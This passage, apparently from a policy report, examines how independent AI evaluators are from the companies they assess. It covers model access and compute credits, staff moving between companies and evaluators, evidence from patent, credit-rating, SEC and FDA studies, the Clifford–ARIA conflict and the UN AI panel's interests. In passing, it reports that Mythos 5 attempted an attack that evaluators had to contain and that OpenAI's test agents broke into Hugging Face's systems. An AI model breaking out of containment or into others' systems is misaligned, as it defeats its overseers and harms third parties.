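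Anthropic gave no reason for the exclusion and did not connect it with the July findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The White House's request is a better explanation than retaliation. OpenAI received the same request, and Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the American government to give more domestic and international partners access. The American government had also temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, before the institute's findings. So the episode is good evidence that an evaluator can lose access suddenly, but it does little to show that companies retaliate against critics.

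The institute does not seem to have become more cautious afterwards. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal, the AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and how alignment failures contributed. The study describes the attempt as a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. An institute desperate to please Anthropic would probably have said less about the incident.

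This is encouraging, but it was an easy case because the incident was already public, the institute had its own containment failures to explain, and Anthropic was carrying out a similar analysis. A better test of independence would be an unwelcome finding known only to the institute and the company. The public would learn of such a finding only if somebody published or leaked it.

### Designing a test and having the means to run it

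The September episode is an extreme version of a problem that Adan and colleagues found throughout AI evaluation. Their framework separates control over the design of a test from control over the infrastructure needed to run it. Design includes which harms to look for, which tasks to set and how to score the answers. Infrastructure includes computing, data, funding and access to the model.

An evaluator can control the design of a test without controlling the infrastructure needed to run it, or the reverse. A team that controls both is limited mainly by its budget. One that controls only the design may have no dependable way to carry out its ideas, while one that controls only the infrastructure runs tests that others designed. A participant that controls neither may still do useful work, such as translating questions or collecting medical scans, but others decide its purpose.

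Adan and colleagues rated two of the African projects they studied as highly independent, and neither relied on free credits. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tests speech recognition, used about 20 hours of computing paid for by the Hewlett Foundation. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti, a collection of social media posts for testing language models, used their own computers and bought the rest of the computing they needed. Both projects were cheap, so a small test can be independent without costing much. A government searching for dangerous abilities in the largest models would need far more computing.

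African researchers designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, but they tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors worked at the company. They also tested a model from Anthropic. The team published its results, and Adan and colleagues report no interference. But the researchers could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended the work by withdrawing access.

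The published terms of company credits offer researchers little security. Adan and colleagues examined programmes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Cohere and found that none renews automatically. Researchers get a fixed amount, or support for one project, and must then apply again. Amazon's research credits last 12 months. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. By contrast, the Lacuna Fund, a charitable programme that Google's philanthropic arm helps finance, requires recipients to make their data and results public.

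The framework's treatment of credits is inconsistent. Adan and colleagues say they count credits as partial control over infrastructure, but they gave that rating to only one of the four projects that relied on credits. They rated the other three, including Uhura, as having no control. Those three may have depended on outsiders in other ways, such as needing access to closed models. Applying the stated rule consistently would move all three into a more favourable category, although their independence would probably still count as partial.

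The network's joint tests are a useful comparison with the African projects because most of the network's members are rich countries. If lack of money were the only obstacle, these governments should all have been able to design and run tests. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, producing 29 records. Seven are blank because the report on the first exercise named only the three countries that led it.

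In eight of the remaining 22 cases, the member led all or part of the exercise and also ran models. In the other 14, the member had a supporting role, and it ran models in only five. The table groups members with the same record and shows how many exercises each member played each role in.

| Members | Led and ran models | Ran models in a supporting role | Supported without running models |
|---|---|---|---|
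| Singapore and the United Kingdom | 3 | None | None |
| Japan and the United States | 1 | None | 1 |
| Australia | None | 2 | None |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | None | 1 | 1 |
| Canada and Kenya | None | None | 2 |

Canada is the most informative case because it is a rich country with many AI researchers, yet there is no record of it running a model in any of the exercises. Its staff translated and checked material in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analysis for both languages, much as Kenya's did for Kiswahili. Perhaps Canada chose this role because it made good use of its language skills, but the published reports don't show whether it did. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other participants.

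This division of labour can make it harder to catch mistakes. In the exercise on AI agents, the leading institutes used other AI models to score the answers. These scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the model, and usually did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they couldn't change the scoring system. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of labour caused the errors, and the scorers might have done poorly in these languages whoever had designed them.

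The UK institute looks like one of the strongest members in these exercises, since it led part of all three. But when it tests unreleased models, which the joint exercises did not cover, it designs its own tests and depends on access that the developer can withdraw. Under the framework's definitions, this puts the institute, the best-funded public evaluator, in a position rather like Uhura's.

### What an evaluator can least afford to lose

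The danger of depending on industry varies with the type of support, who can withdraw it, how quickly they can do so, and whether the evaluator could replace it.

| Support | Who can withdraw it | How quickly | What the evaluator would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee set by law | The legislature, but no single company | Usually when the law comes up for renewal | Staff and capacity across the agency |
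| Cash grant | The donor | Usually once the current grant ends | Future projects, which taxes could fund instead |
| Compute credits | The company that supplies them | When the credits expire, or sooner if the terms allow | The ability to run or repeat tests, unless it can buy computing elsewhere |
| Access to an unreleased model | The developer, sometimes at its government's request | Immediately | Any chance to test that model before release |

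Money is the easiest of the three to replace. The British government could match OpenAI's £5.6 million from taxes, and the institute's testers would hardly notice. Computing credits are somewhat harder to replace, because a body that has built its work on one company's computers may need time and money to move. But several companies sell computing, so an evaluator that falls out with one can switch to another.

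Only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Anthropic model. The institute can test the public version once it is on sale, but by then the company has already decided to release it. The institute would also still lack the versions without safeguards and the technical details that make its tests more thorough. Access therefore probably gives companies more influence over evaluators than money does. Because access involves no payment, a register of gifts modelled on Open Payments would not record it.

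A legal right to test models would reduce this dependence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need new legislation to give its institute this right, whereas the EU AI Office already has such powers. Even a law might not have prevented the interruption of September 2026, because American companies held the models and their own government had asked them to wait. A British law could have threatened penalties for companies that sell in Britain, but those companies would then have had to choose between complying with it and doing what the American government asked.

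## What happens when staff move between AI companies and the bodies that test them?

Many people who know how to test advanced AI models learned to do it at the companies that build them. Public evaluators therefore recruit from those companies, and some of their staff later go back. These moves bring in scarce skills, but they can give a tester or adviser a personal stake in how one company does.

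### Four kinds of tie

Staff seconded to a testing body while their company still pays them have the most direct tie to that company. It decides their salaries and promotions, so they have a reason to protect its product. They may also learn things about rival models that their employer would like to know.

If a recruit keeps shares in the AI company she left, her savings still depend on its value, so she gains if its model gets a good report or a competitor's gets a bad one. She can end this conflict of interest by selling the shares.

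An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with every developer, because she doesn't know which ones will be hiring when she leaves. This is true even if she owns no shares and has never worked in the industry. But companies want capable people, so she also has a reason to test their models hard to show her skill.

Finally, an adviser may hold a public post and a company post at once. The company pays her to advance its interests, while the public body expects her to set them aside. Even if she never influences a decision in the company's favour, her knowledge of what the government plans to fund or buy could help the company.

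Most of the research concerns officials who later take jobs in industry. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* describes one theory that officials who want industry jobs may go easy on companies, and an opposing theory that they may work harder to acquire valuable knowledge. Researchers have found evidence for both.

### Patent examiners who favoured future employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether inventors get patents. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a newly qualified patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. The law firm's name appears at the top of the office's letters, so examiners always know which firm filed the application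 they are deciding.

The data covered just over a million patent applications, of which 63% succeeded. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. This difference remained when the researchers compared each examiner's decisions only with her own other decisions and accounted for some firms succeeding more often with every examiner.

The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialty, so a firm is unlikely to do well with a particular examiner just because it happened to send her better applications. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also later received 21% to 27% fewer citations than other patents. Citations are only a rough measure of quality, but better applications should have led to more of them.

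Examiners were also more generous to firms that might have hired them but didn't, with grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer. Examiners who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. Examiners favoured their future employers less in years when firms were hiring few people. An examiner's preference for one firm's work would not explain all of these patterns.

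Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of these patterns requires an explicit deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) explain in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that this makes the problem hard to police, because a bribe requires an agreement that a whistleblower could expose, while an official can work out what pleases employers by watching whom they have hired before.

The patent office may be unusually vulnerable because busy supervisors approve most decisions without much checking. An AI evaluation usually involves several people, so one lenient tester would find it harder to change the result.

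### Credit analysts who were more accurate, with exceptions

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other companies they rated. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

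The prospect of a better job can also improve an analyst's work. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of complex securities between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of them later joined a prestigious investment bank that brought deals to Moody's. A separate team at Moody's later corrected inaccurate ratings, and Kempf used the size of these corrections to measure each analyst's accuracy.

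Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to get a job at one of the banks, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. Talented analysts might have been this accurate even without hoping for a bank job, so Kempf looked at how individual analysts' accuracy changed when their chances of getting one rose, for example because banks were recruiting more. An increase of one standard deviation in those chances improved their accuracy by an estimated 38% to 44%.

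But analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were also more likely to be hired by that bank. In their last year at Moody's, the quality of their ratings of their future employers' securities began to decline, according to ProMarket. An analyst could therefore work harder overall and still favour the bank she was about to join.

### Enforcement lawyers who were tougher

The best-known evidence on the other side is a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

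The researchers measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, the likelihood of criminal proceedings, and how often the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. All three were higher when the SEC lawyer later joined a firm that defended clients against the agency, according to IR Magazine. However, *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, a summary from Columbia Business School, reports that the study also found some signs that lawyers curried favour with future employers.

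These lawyers' future employers were not the companies they were suing. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who knows how to win such a case, and it loses little if she was hard on a company that wasn't its client at the time. The best lawyers may also have received the strongest cases, so the results may partly reflect how cases were assigned rather than how hard the lawyers tried.

Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite two studies that found no sign of capture among bank examiners. Those studies compared different states or periods, which makes favouritism towards a single future employer easy to miss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reasonably concludes that the effects vary by agency.

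Whether staff favour a future employer seems to depend on what that employer gains. Patent examiners and credit analysts could do their future employers a direct favour, and on average they did. The SEC lawyers mostly lacked that opportunity and had more to gain from a reputation for toughness.

An AI evaluator who wants a job at a developer has reason to search hard for dangerous flaws, because the developer would like to hire someone who can find them before its customers do. But the developer might be less pleased to see those flaws in a public report. The evaluator's safest way to impress it would be to find every flaw, tell the company, and write cautiously for everyone else. Nobody has tested whether evaluators behave this way. If they do, it would affect what they conclude and publish more than how well they test.

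### Why evaluators hire from industry

If evaluation bodies refused to hire anyone who had worked at an AI company, they would lose many of the best candidates. The methods for uncovering a model's hidden abilities or getting around its safeguards change from month to month, and much of the relevant experience is inside a few companies. An evaluator without people who have that experience might trust a developer's account of its own tests because its staff could not spot what was missing.

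Lower pay also makes recruitment harder. In 2025 the UK institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for senior researchers, while Anthropic was advertising research jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000 a year, not counting any shares. A candidate for the public job would already be giving up a lot of money, and may refuse if she must also give up shares or promise not to return to industry.

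Restrictions on later jobs could also lower the quality of the work. Kempf warns that a broad ban would weaken analysts' incentive to develop their skills, and suggests that barring moves only to companies an analyst had recently rated would do less damage. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not justify restrictions on their own, because restrictions could discourage talented people from joining the patent office.

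A narrow ban is harder to design for AI. A credit analyst who can't join one bank has many others to choose from, but if a tester has recently assessed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a ban on joining those companies might rule out most of the employers who want to hire her.

These arguments justify hiring people from industry, but they don't justify every tie those people bring. A former OpenAI engineer can sell her shares without losing her knowledge. She can also stay out of tests of OpenAI's models at first, if the evaluator has enough other people who can run those tests. A large evaluator such as the UK institute can arrange this more easily than a small team.

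### Moves in both directions

The UK institute has recruited senior people from AI companies since its early days. Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind to lead research. The Cabinet Office announced that when Leung became Vice-Chair in September 2026, she also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. None of the posts in the announcement is at an AI developer.

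People have moved the other way in the United States. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, led it when it signed its agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. She left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. There is no evidence that she was seeking a job there when the centre negotiated the agreement, or that the move affected its terms. Outsiders could judge such cases more easily if the agreements were public.

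In 2026 the White House pushed Collin Burns out of the top job at the US centre four days after he started, apparently because of his background at Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to The Hill's account in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason.

A director with recent ties to Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest when the centre tested Anthropic's models. But the reported reason for the removal was the company's quarrel with the administration, not a rule that treats ties to every developer alike. Removing people over their links to a company the government dislikes could also make the centre less independent, because the remaining staff may worry about how the White House will see their findings.

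Public examples of secondments from AI developers to the UK institute, the US centre or the EU AI Office are hard to find. Such secondments may be rare, or the evaluators may not announce them, since secondees usually get less publicity than new directors.

The US Tech Force is close to a secondment scheme, though it serves many agencies rather than the US centre in particular. The Trump administration launched it in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for about two years. Partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, can nominate their employees and have agreed to consider hiring people who complete the programme. Like a paid secondee, an engineer on leave from one of these companies expects to return, so she has much the same reason to protect it.

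### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The fullest public record of a conflict between a post at an AI company and a British public post concerns the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which uses taxpayers' money to fund ambitious science, much of it involving AI. Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since its creation in 2022. He had also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser, written the government's AI action plan and helped to set up the taskforce that became the UK institute.

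On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford was joining as managing director for international affairs. He would lead its work with governments outside North America as part of a policy team of 70, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which holds a commercial licence with Anthropic. He would therefore chair a public agency while working for one of its suppliers, and his company job would include dealing with the government that appointed him.

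The government had known of Clifford's plan for almost five weeks. Officials learned of it on 31 July and assessed whether he could continue as chair, according to McDonald (2026), the science minister who later replied to Parliament. In August they agreed that he could continue if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and followed safeguards on what he had learned at ARIA. The department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official, approved the arrangement.

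Anthropic defended its hiring of Matt Clifford, then chair of the UK innovation agency ARIA, on the day of the announcement. The company said that ARIA's executives, not its chair, handled procurement and spending on individual programmes, as Figueiredo reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (2026). It also said that Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with Anthropic and could not see them, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

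Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, on 4 September to object. The committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls Clifford's plan to keep both posts "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, what assessment it had made before agreeing to the plan, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

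Clifford decided to resign two days later and announced it on 7 September. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Secretary, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, so he would hold both posts for about two more months.

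Liam Byrne wrote to Reynolds on the day of the announcement. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked whether the government would publish its assessment and review the rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. He also complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September and set out the rules for Clifford's remaining weeks. Clifford had to stay out of discussions and decisions about the AI sector that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, keep sensitive government information confidential, and avoid using his position to raise Anthropic's profile or help it raise money. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using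 the safeguards.

The ban on partnerships is stronger than recusal, because if Clifford had only recused himself, his colleagues would still have been deciding whether to work with their chair's other employer. But several other rules relied on Clifford to notice his own conflicts. For example, he was supposed to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might clash with his duties as chair. This is a weak safeguard even for an honest person, because the auditors and agents in the psychology experiments were poor judges of their own bias.

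McDonald listed the safeguards but did not publish the assessment behind them. He also did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve. He said he was confident in the arrangements and that officials would review how the new department manages conflicts of interest.

Nobody has accused Clifford of misusing either post, and ARIA and Anthropic both said the two roles had stayed separate. The weakness was in the government's decision, because he worked for a leading AI company while chairing an agency whose work often involves AI. He could easily stay out of one contract, but avoiding every discussion that involved AI would have meant missing much of the board's business. Otherwise, the government would have had to define his conflict narrowly.

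Holding two posts is less of a problem when the public one carries little authority. ARIA's *Board and Advisors* page, for example, has listed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as an adviser. An adviser can influence an agency but doesn't run its board.

### The rules on shares and later jobs

British civil servants must declare shareholdings that could conflict with their work, and their department can tell them to sell. The public doesn't always see these declarations. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists directorships and outside posts but leaves out personal shareholdings, which board members and programme directors disclosed only to the agency. ARIA could therefore act on a conflict of interest, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

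The rules on later employment apply to ministers and civil servants for up to two years after they leave. The rules usually allow a move with conditions, such as a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Two recent cases involve Anthropic. In one, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* says that the former Prime Minister had not had access to government information for 14 months and would not advise the company on specific UK policies. It acknowledges that some of what he knew might still be useful.

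*Advice letter Liam Booth-Smith External Affairs Anthropic PBC* applies similar reasoning to Sunak's former chief of staff, who had been out of government for over eleven months. The Cabinet Office did not think he had particularly sensitive information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage.

A waiting period works well against the misuse of information that goes out of date, but less well against the favouritism that Tabakovic and Wollmann found. An official willing to wait a year for a job still has a reason to please the employer before leaving office.

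American ethics law is stricter in some ways. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from working personally and substantially on a specific matter that affects their finances. A tester with a large holding in a developer would normally have to sell it, stay out of tests that could affect the developer's value, or get a waiver. The official who appointed her can grant a waiver after deciding that her holding is too small to be likely to affect her work.

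The same law applies once an employee starts negotiating for a job with a company, but not while she only hopes for one. Much of the problem probably arises before any negotiation, since the patent examiners favoured firms that never hired them. After leaving government, she can never represent a company to the government on a specific matter she worked on personally and substantially, but she can usually take the job.

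Another section of the code generally prohibits private employers from topping up a federal employee's salary for government work, although some exchange schemes are exempt. This rules out many paid secondments but doesn't stop a company from keeping the employee's job open. A separate regulation normally bars new recruits from matters involving a former employer for a year, but the agency can make an exception if it needs them.

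The EU AI Office's permanent officials follow the general EU staff rules. They must tell the Commission about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and it can forbid the move or attach conditions. Senior officials may not, in principle, lobby their former colleagues for the first 12 months after leaving.

### Anthropic shares after the stock market listing

These rules became more important when Anthropic became publicly traded in late 2026. Before then, its employees could usually sell their shares only when the company or its investors arranged a sale. A recruit to a public evaluator could fairly say that she had no quick way to get rid of her shares, and nobody could be sure what they were worth.

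Now the shares have a price that changes every trading day. At $100 a share, for example, a former employee with 10,000 shares would own $1 million of stock and would gain or lose $10,000 if an evaluator's report moved the price by 1%.

The listing also makes the conflict easier to remove, because an evaluator can require recruits to sell their shares before they start work. Early employees often agree not to sell straight after the offering, so they may have to wait some months. Shares that an employee has not yet fully earned are harder to deal with. If the company lets her keep earning them while she is on leave to work in government, her stake in it will grow throughout her time there.

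Anthropic's listing loosened the American rules in one respect. A long-standing regulation lets federal employees work on matters involving a company if they own no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded shares. This exemption did not cover Anthropic while it was private. A federal tester can now own up to $15,000 of its shares and still assess its models without a waiver. The limit is a reasonable way to avoid fuss over trivial investments, but $15,000 is far more than the value of the meals that changed doctors' prescribing.

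Evaluators must also worry about staff who have never worked in the industry, since anyone can now buy AI companies' shares. A tester who discovers a serious flaw in an unreleased model knows something that other investors don't. She could profit by selling shares, betting that the price will fall or tipping off a friend, any of which could break insider-trading laws. Asking recruits about their former employers would not catch this. An evaluator would need to restrict trading by everyone who sees unpublished results, including managers and officials who never run a test.

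## Do industry ties change the advice of expert panels?

Members of an expert panel usually keep their ordinary jobs while they serve, so many have current ties to industry. A testing institute can ask recruits to leave their old employers and sell their shares, but a panel that meets a few times a year can hardly ask the same of a professor with a consulting contract. The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from the committees that advise the FDA on medicines, because their members vote in public and researchers can compare the votes with the members' reported interests.

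### Votes on new drugs

The FDA calls an advisory committee when it wants outside opinions on a drug, often because the case is difficult. The members, mostly academic doctors and scientists, hear from the company (the sponsor) and from FDA staff. They then vote on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the agency can overrule them.

The largest study of votes by FDA advisory committees is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). It covers 1,379 members and almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years. Pham-Kanter separated members with financial ties only to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors, a distinction that earlier researchers had mostly overlooked.

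On average, a member had a 52% chance of voting in the sponsor's favour. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for any of its competitors. For this last group, the reported statistics are consistent with anything from about 64% to 94%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no bias towards the sponsor.

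This last result has several possible explanations. A cardiologist who consults for five makers of heart drugs gains little if one of them wins an approval, and the other four may lose sales. She also depends less on any one client, so annoying one would do her less harm. Or perhaps companies compete to hire the strongest experts, who are harder to sway. We can't determine from the voting data which explanation is right.

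The data also can't prove that the money changed anyone's vote. As in the prescribing studies, companies choose whom to pay, so a paid member might have voted for the drug anyway. Members who serve on a company's advisory board also spend hours hearing its view of its own products, which could bias them even without payment. The agents in the valuation experiments became biased just by working through one side's case.

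An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006), examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. Across all the meetings, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only about 1% recused themselves. At the 76 meetings that voted on a particular drug, the study found a weak relationship between some types of conflict and how members voted. Excluding the members with conflicts would have made most of these votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed any of the outcomes.

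The researchers worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter rules, so they had no obvious reason to play down the effect. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

These results are compatible with Pham-Kanter's. If one member of a 12-person committee has ties only to the sponsor, her chance of voting for the drug rises from 52% to 63%. This adds about a tenth of a vote to the expected count in favour, which will rarely change the outcome.

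Several such members can decide a close vote, however. In December 2011 an FDA committee voted 15 to 11 that the benefits of birth-control pills such as Bayer's Yaz and Yasmin outweighed their risks, which include blood clots. Journalists later reported that four members had ties to the pills' manufacturers and that all four had voted in favour. Without their votes, the result would have been 11 to 11. *Red Tape Tightrope* (2014), a law review article, discusses the case among the arguments for tighter rules. The FDA let the four members vote but stopped another, Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, from voting because he had publicly advised women not to take the pills.

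### Ties at one remove

FDA committees also include a patient representative and a consumer representative. These members seldom take money from drug companies themselves, but many help run charities that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group with drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

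Members often did not mention these ties at the meeting. Part of the problem may be the FDA's disclosure form, which covers them in a section titled "Other Involvements" that makes up about 2% of the form. The instructions give examples that suit scientists, such as gifts of research materials, and do not mention advocacy groups. The FDA can allow a member with such a tie to take part, but it has never published these permissions.

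Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were and did not test whether the ties affected votes. Patients' representatives may also have their own reasons to favour approval, such as having few other treatments. But at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, and the FDA says it values members mainly for their contributions to the discussion, which vote counts don't measure.

### Clinical guidelines

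Panels that write clinical guidelines probably influence more prescriptions than FDA committees do, because doctors widely consult their recommendations. The evidence on whether industry ties affect these recommendations is thin. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) could pool only four studies, covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device, but the margin of error ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so chance could explain the difference.

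The result for advisory committee reports was similar, at 1.20 times, and again narrowly missed statistical significance. The association became statistically significant only when the reviewers combined guidelines and committee reports with opinion pieces and literature reviews. The most likely explanation is a modest effect that is hard to measure in so few documents.

### Why rules should distinguish between ties

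Many conflict-of-interest rules depend only on whether a tie exists or how much it is worth. Under a rule that bars anyone who has received more than $10,000 from industry, an expert with $9,000 from the sponsor alone could vote, but one with $3,000 from the sponsor and $3,000 from each of four competitors could not. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the first expert is more likely to favor the sponsor.

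The FDA has had more room for judgement. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, it could grant a waiver if a member's interest was too small to be likely to affect her work, or if the need for her services outweighed the conflict. It considered the type of interest as well as its value. Asking whether the member also works for competitors would be a sensible addition.

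Ties to several companies can still bias a panel member's advice. If panels treated such ties as harmless, a sponsor's favourite consultant could take a small job for a rival to look balanced. Competing companies' interests also cancel out only when the question divides them. Rivals may want a committee to reject one company's new drug, but when the question is whether a whole class of drugs needs a stronger warning, all the makers want the same answer. Expert panels on AI mostly face questions on which developers share an interest, such as how dangerous advanced models are in general, so a member who works with several developers may be no more neutral than one who works with a single developer.

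### The UN panel's members and donors

When the UN's AI panel presented its first report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "fully independent scientific body". 

Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity, but 4 of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies, Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The four are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

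Other members have ties to smaller or non-American companies. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models and is state-owned, so his post ties him to a government as well as a company. Ukraine objected to his links with the bank and abstained when the General Assembly appointed the panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

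In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked four donors for financial and in-kind contributions and said it could not have done its work without them. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established; none is an AI company.

The report's statement on independence says that members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This protects against a minister or employer telling a member what to write. It protects less against the kind of influence that researchers have found in medicine, where doctors prescribed more of a drug after a company bought them lunch, even though nobody instructed them to.

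A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that naming donors is not enough. The panel had not said how much each donor gave, how much of it was cash, or whether the donors had set conditions. It also had not published any declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture", but said readers had to take the panel's independence on trust.

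The UN's own documents support the complaint about money and declarations. The donor page lists four names but no amounts. The UN requires members to declare their interests but, in describing the rule, does not explain who reviews the declarations or when a member must stand aside.

According to the July report, the panel had full discretion over its content, and the UN says that it does not review or approve the findings. The drafting staff answer to the panel on content, though the UN University manages them administratively. The critics overstated their case on this point when they wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work, as they do when they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line.

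The missing declarations matter even for uncontroversial passages, because the public has no way to check whether members helped to draft text about their employers' products. For example, the July report's summary praises AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, and a Google DeepMind research leader sits on the panel. AlphaFold is a standard example of useful AI, and the summary would probably have included it even if she had not been a member.

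Tucker and colleagues also questioned the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which they said matched the research interests of some prominent members. This is a different problem from a financial tie, and declaring interests would not solve it. The critics suggested that the panel explain how it chose its priorities and show where members disagreed. They disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

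### The Byline Times investigation

The dispute grew in September. On the 21st, the panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

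Payments from AI companies should be distinguished from payments by people who have funded those companies. The UN's list of donors to the panel does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The only private donor listed is the Omidyar Network Fund, and the list does not cover the fund's investments.

Donors can also have ties to the panel through members' own organisations, which the list would not show. LawZero, the non-profit that co-chair Yoshua Bengio helps to lead, started in 2025 with support from donors including Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round. Part of Tallinn's wealth depends on Anthropic's value, so his support for a member's organisation is worth declaring, even though he is separate from the company and has spent years funding work on the dangers of AI. The FDA's form made it easy to overlook similar ties between patient representatives and charities with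 drug-company funding.

The UN has reportedly acknowledged conflicts of interest on its panel. Some were bound to arise because the panel includes company employees, and acknowledging them doesn't mean admitting that anyone altered a finding. How the UN handled the conflicts matters more, but it has published no procedure that would show this.

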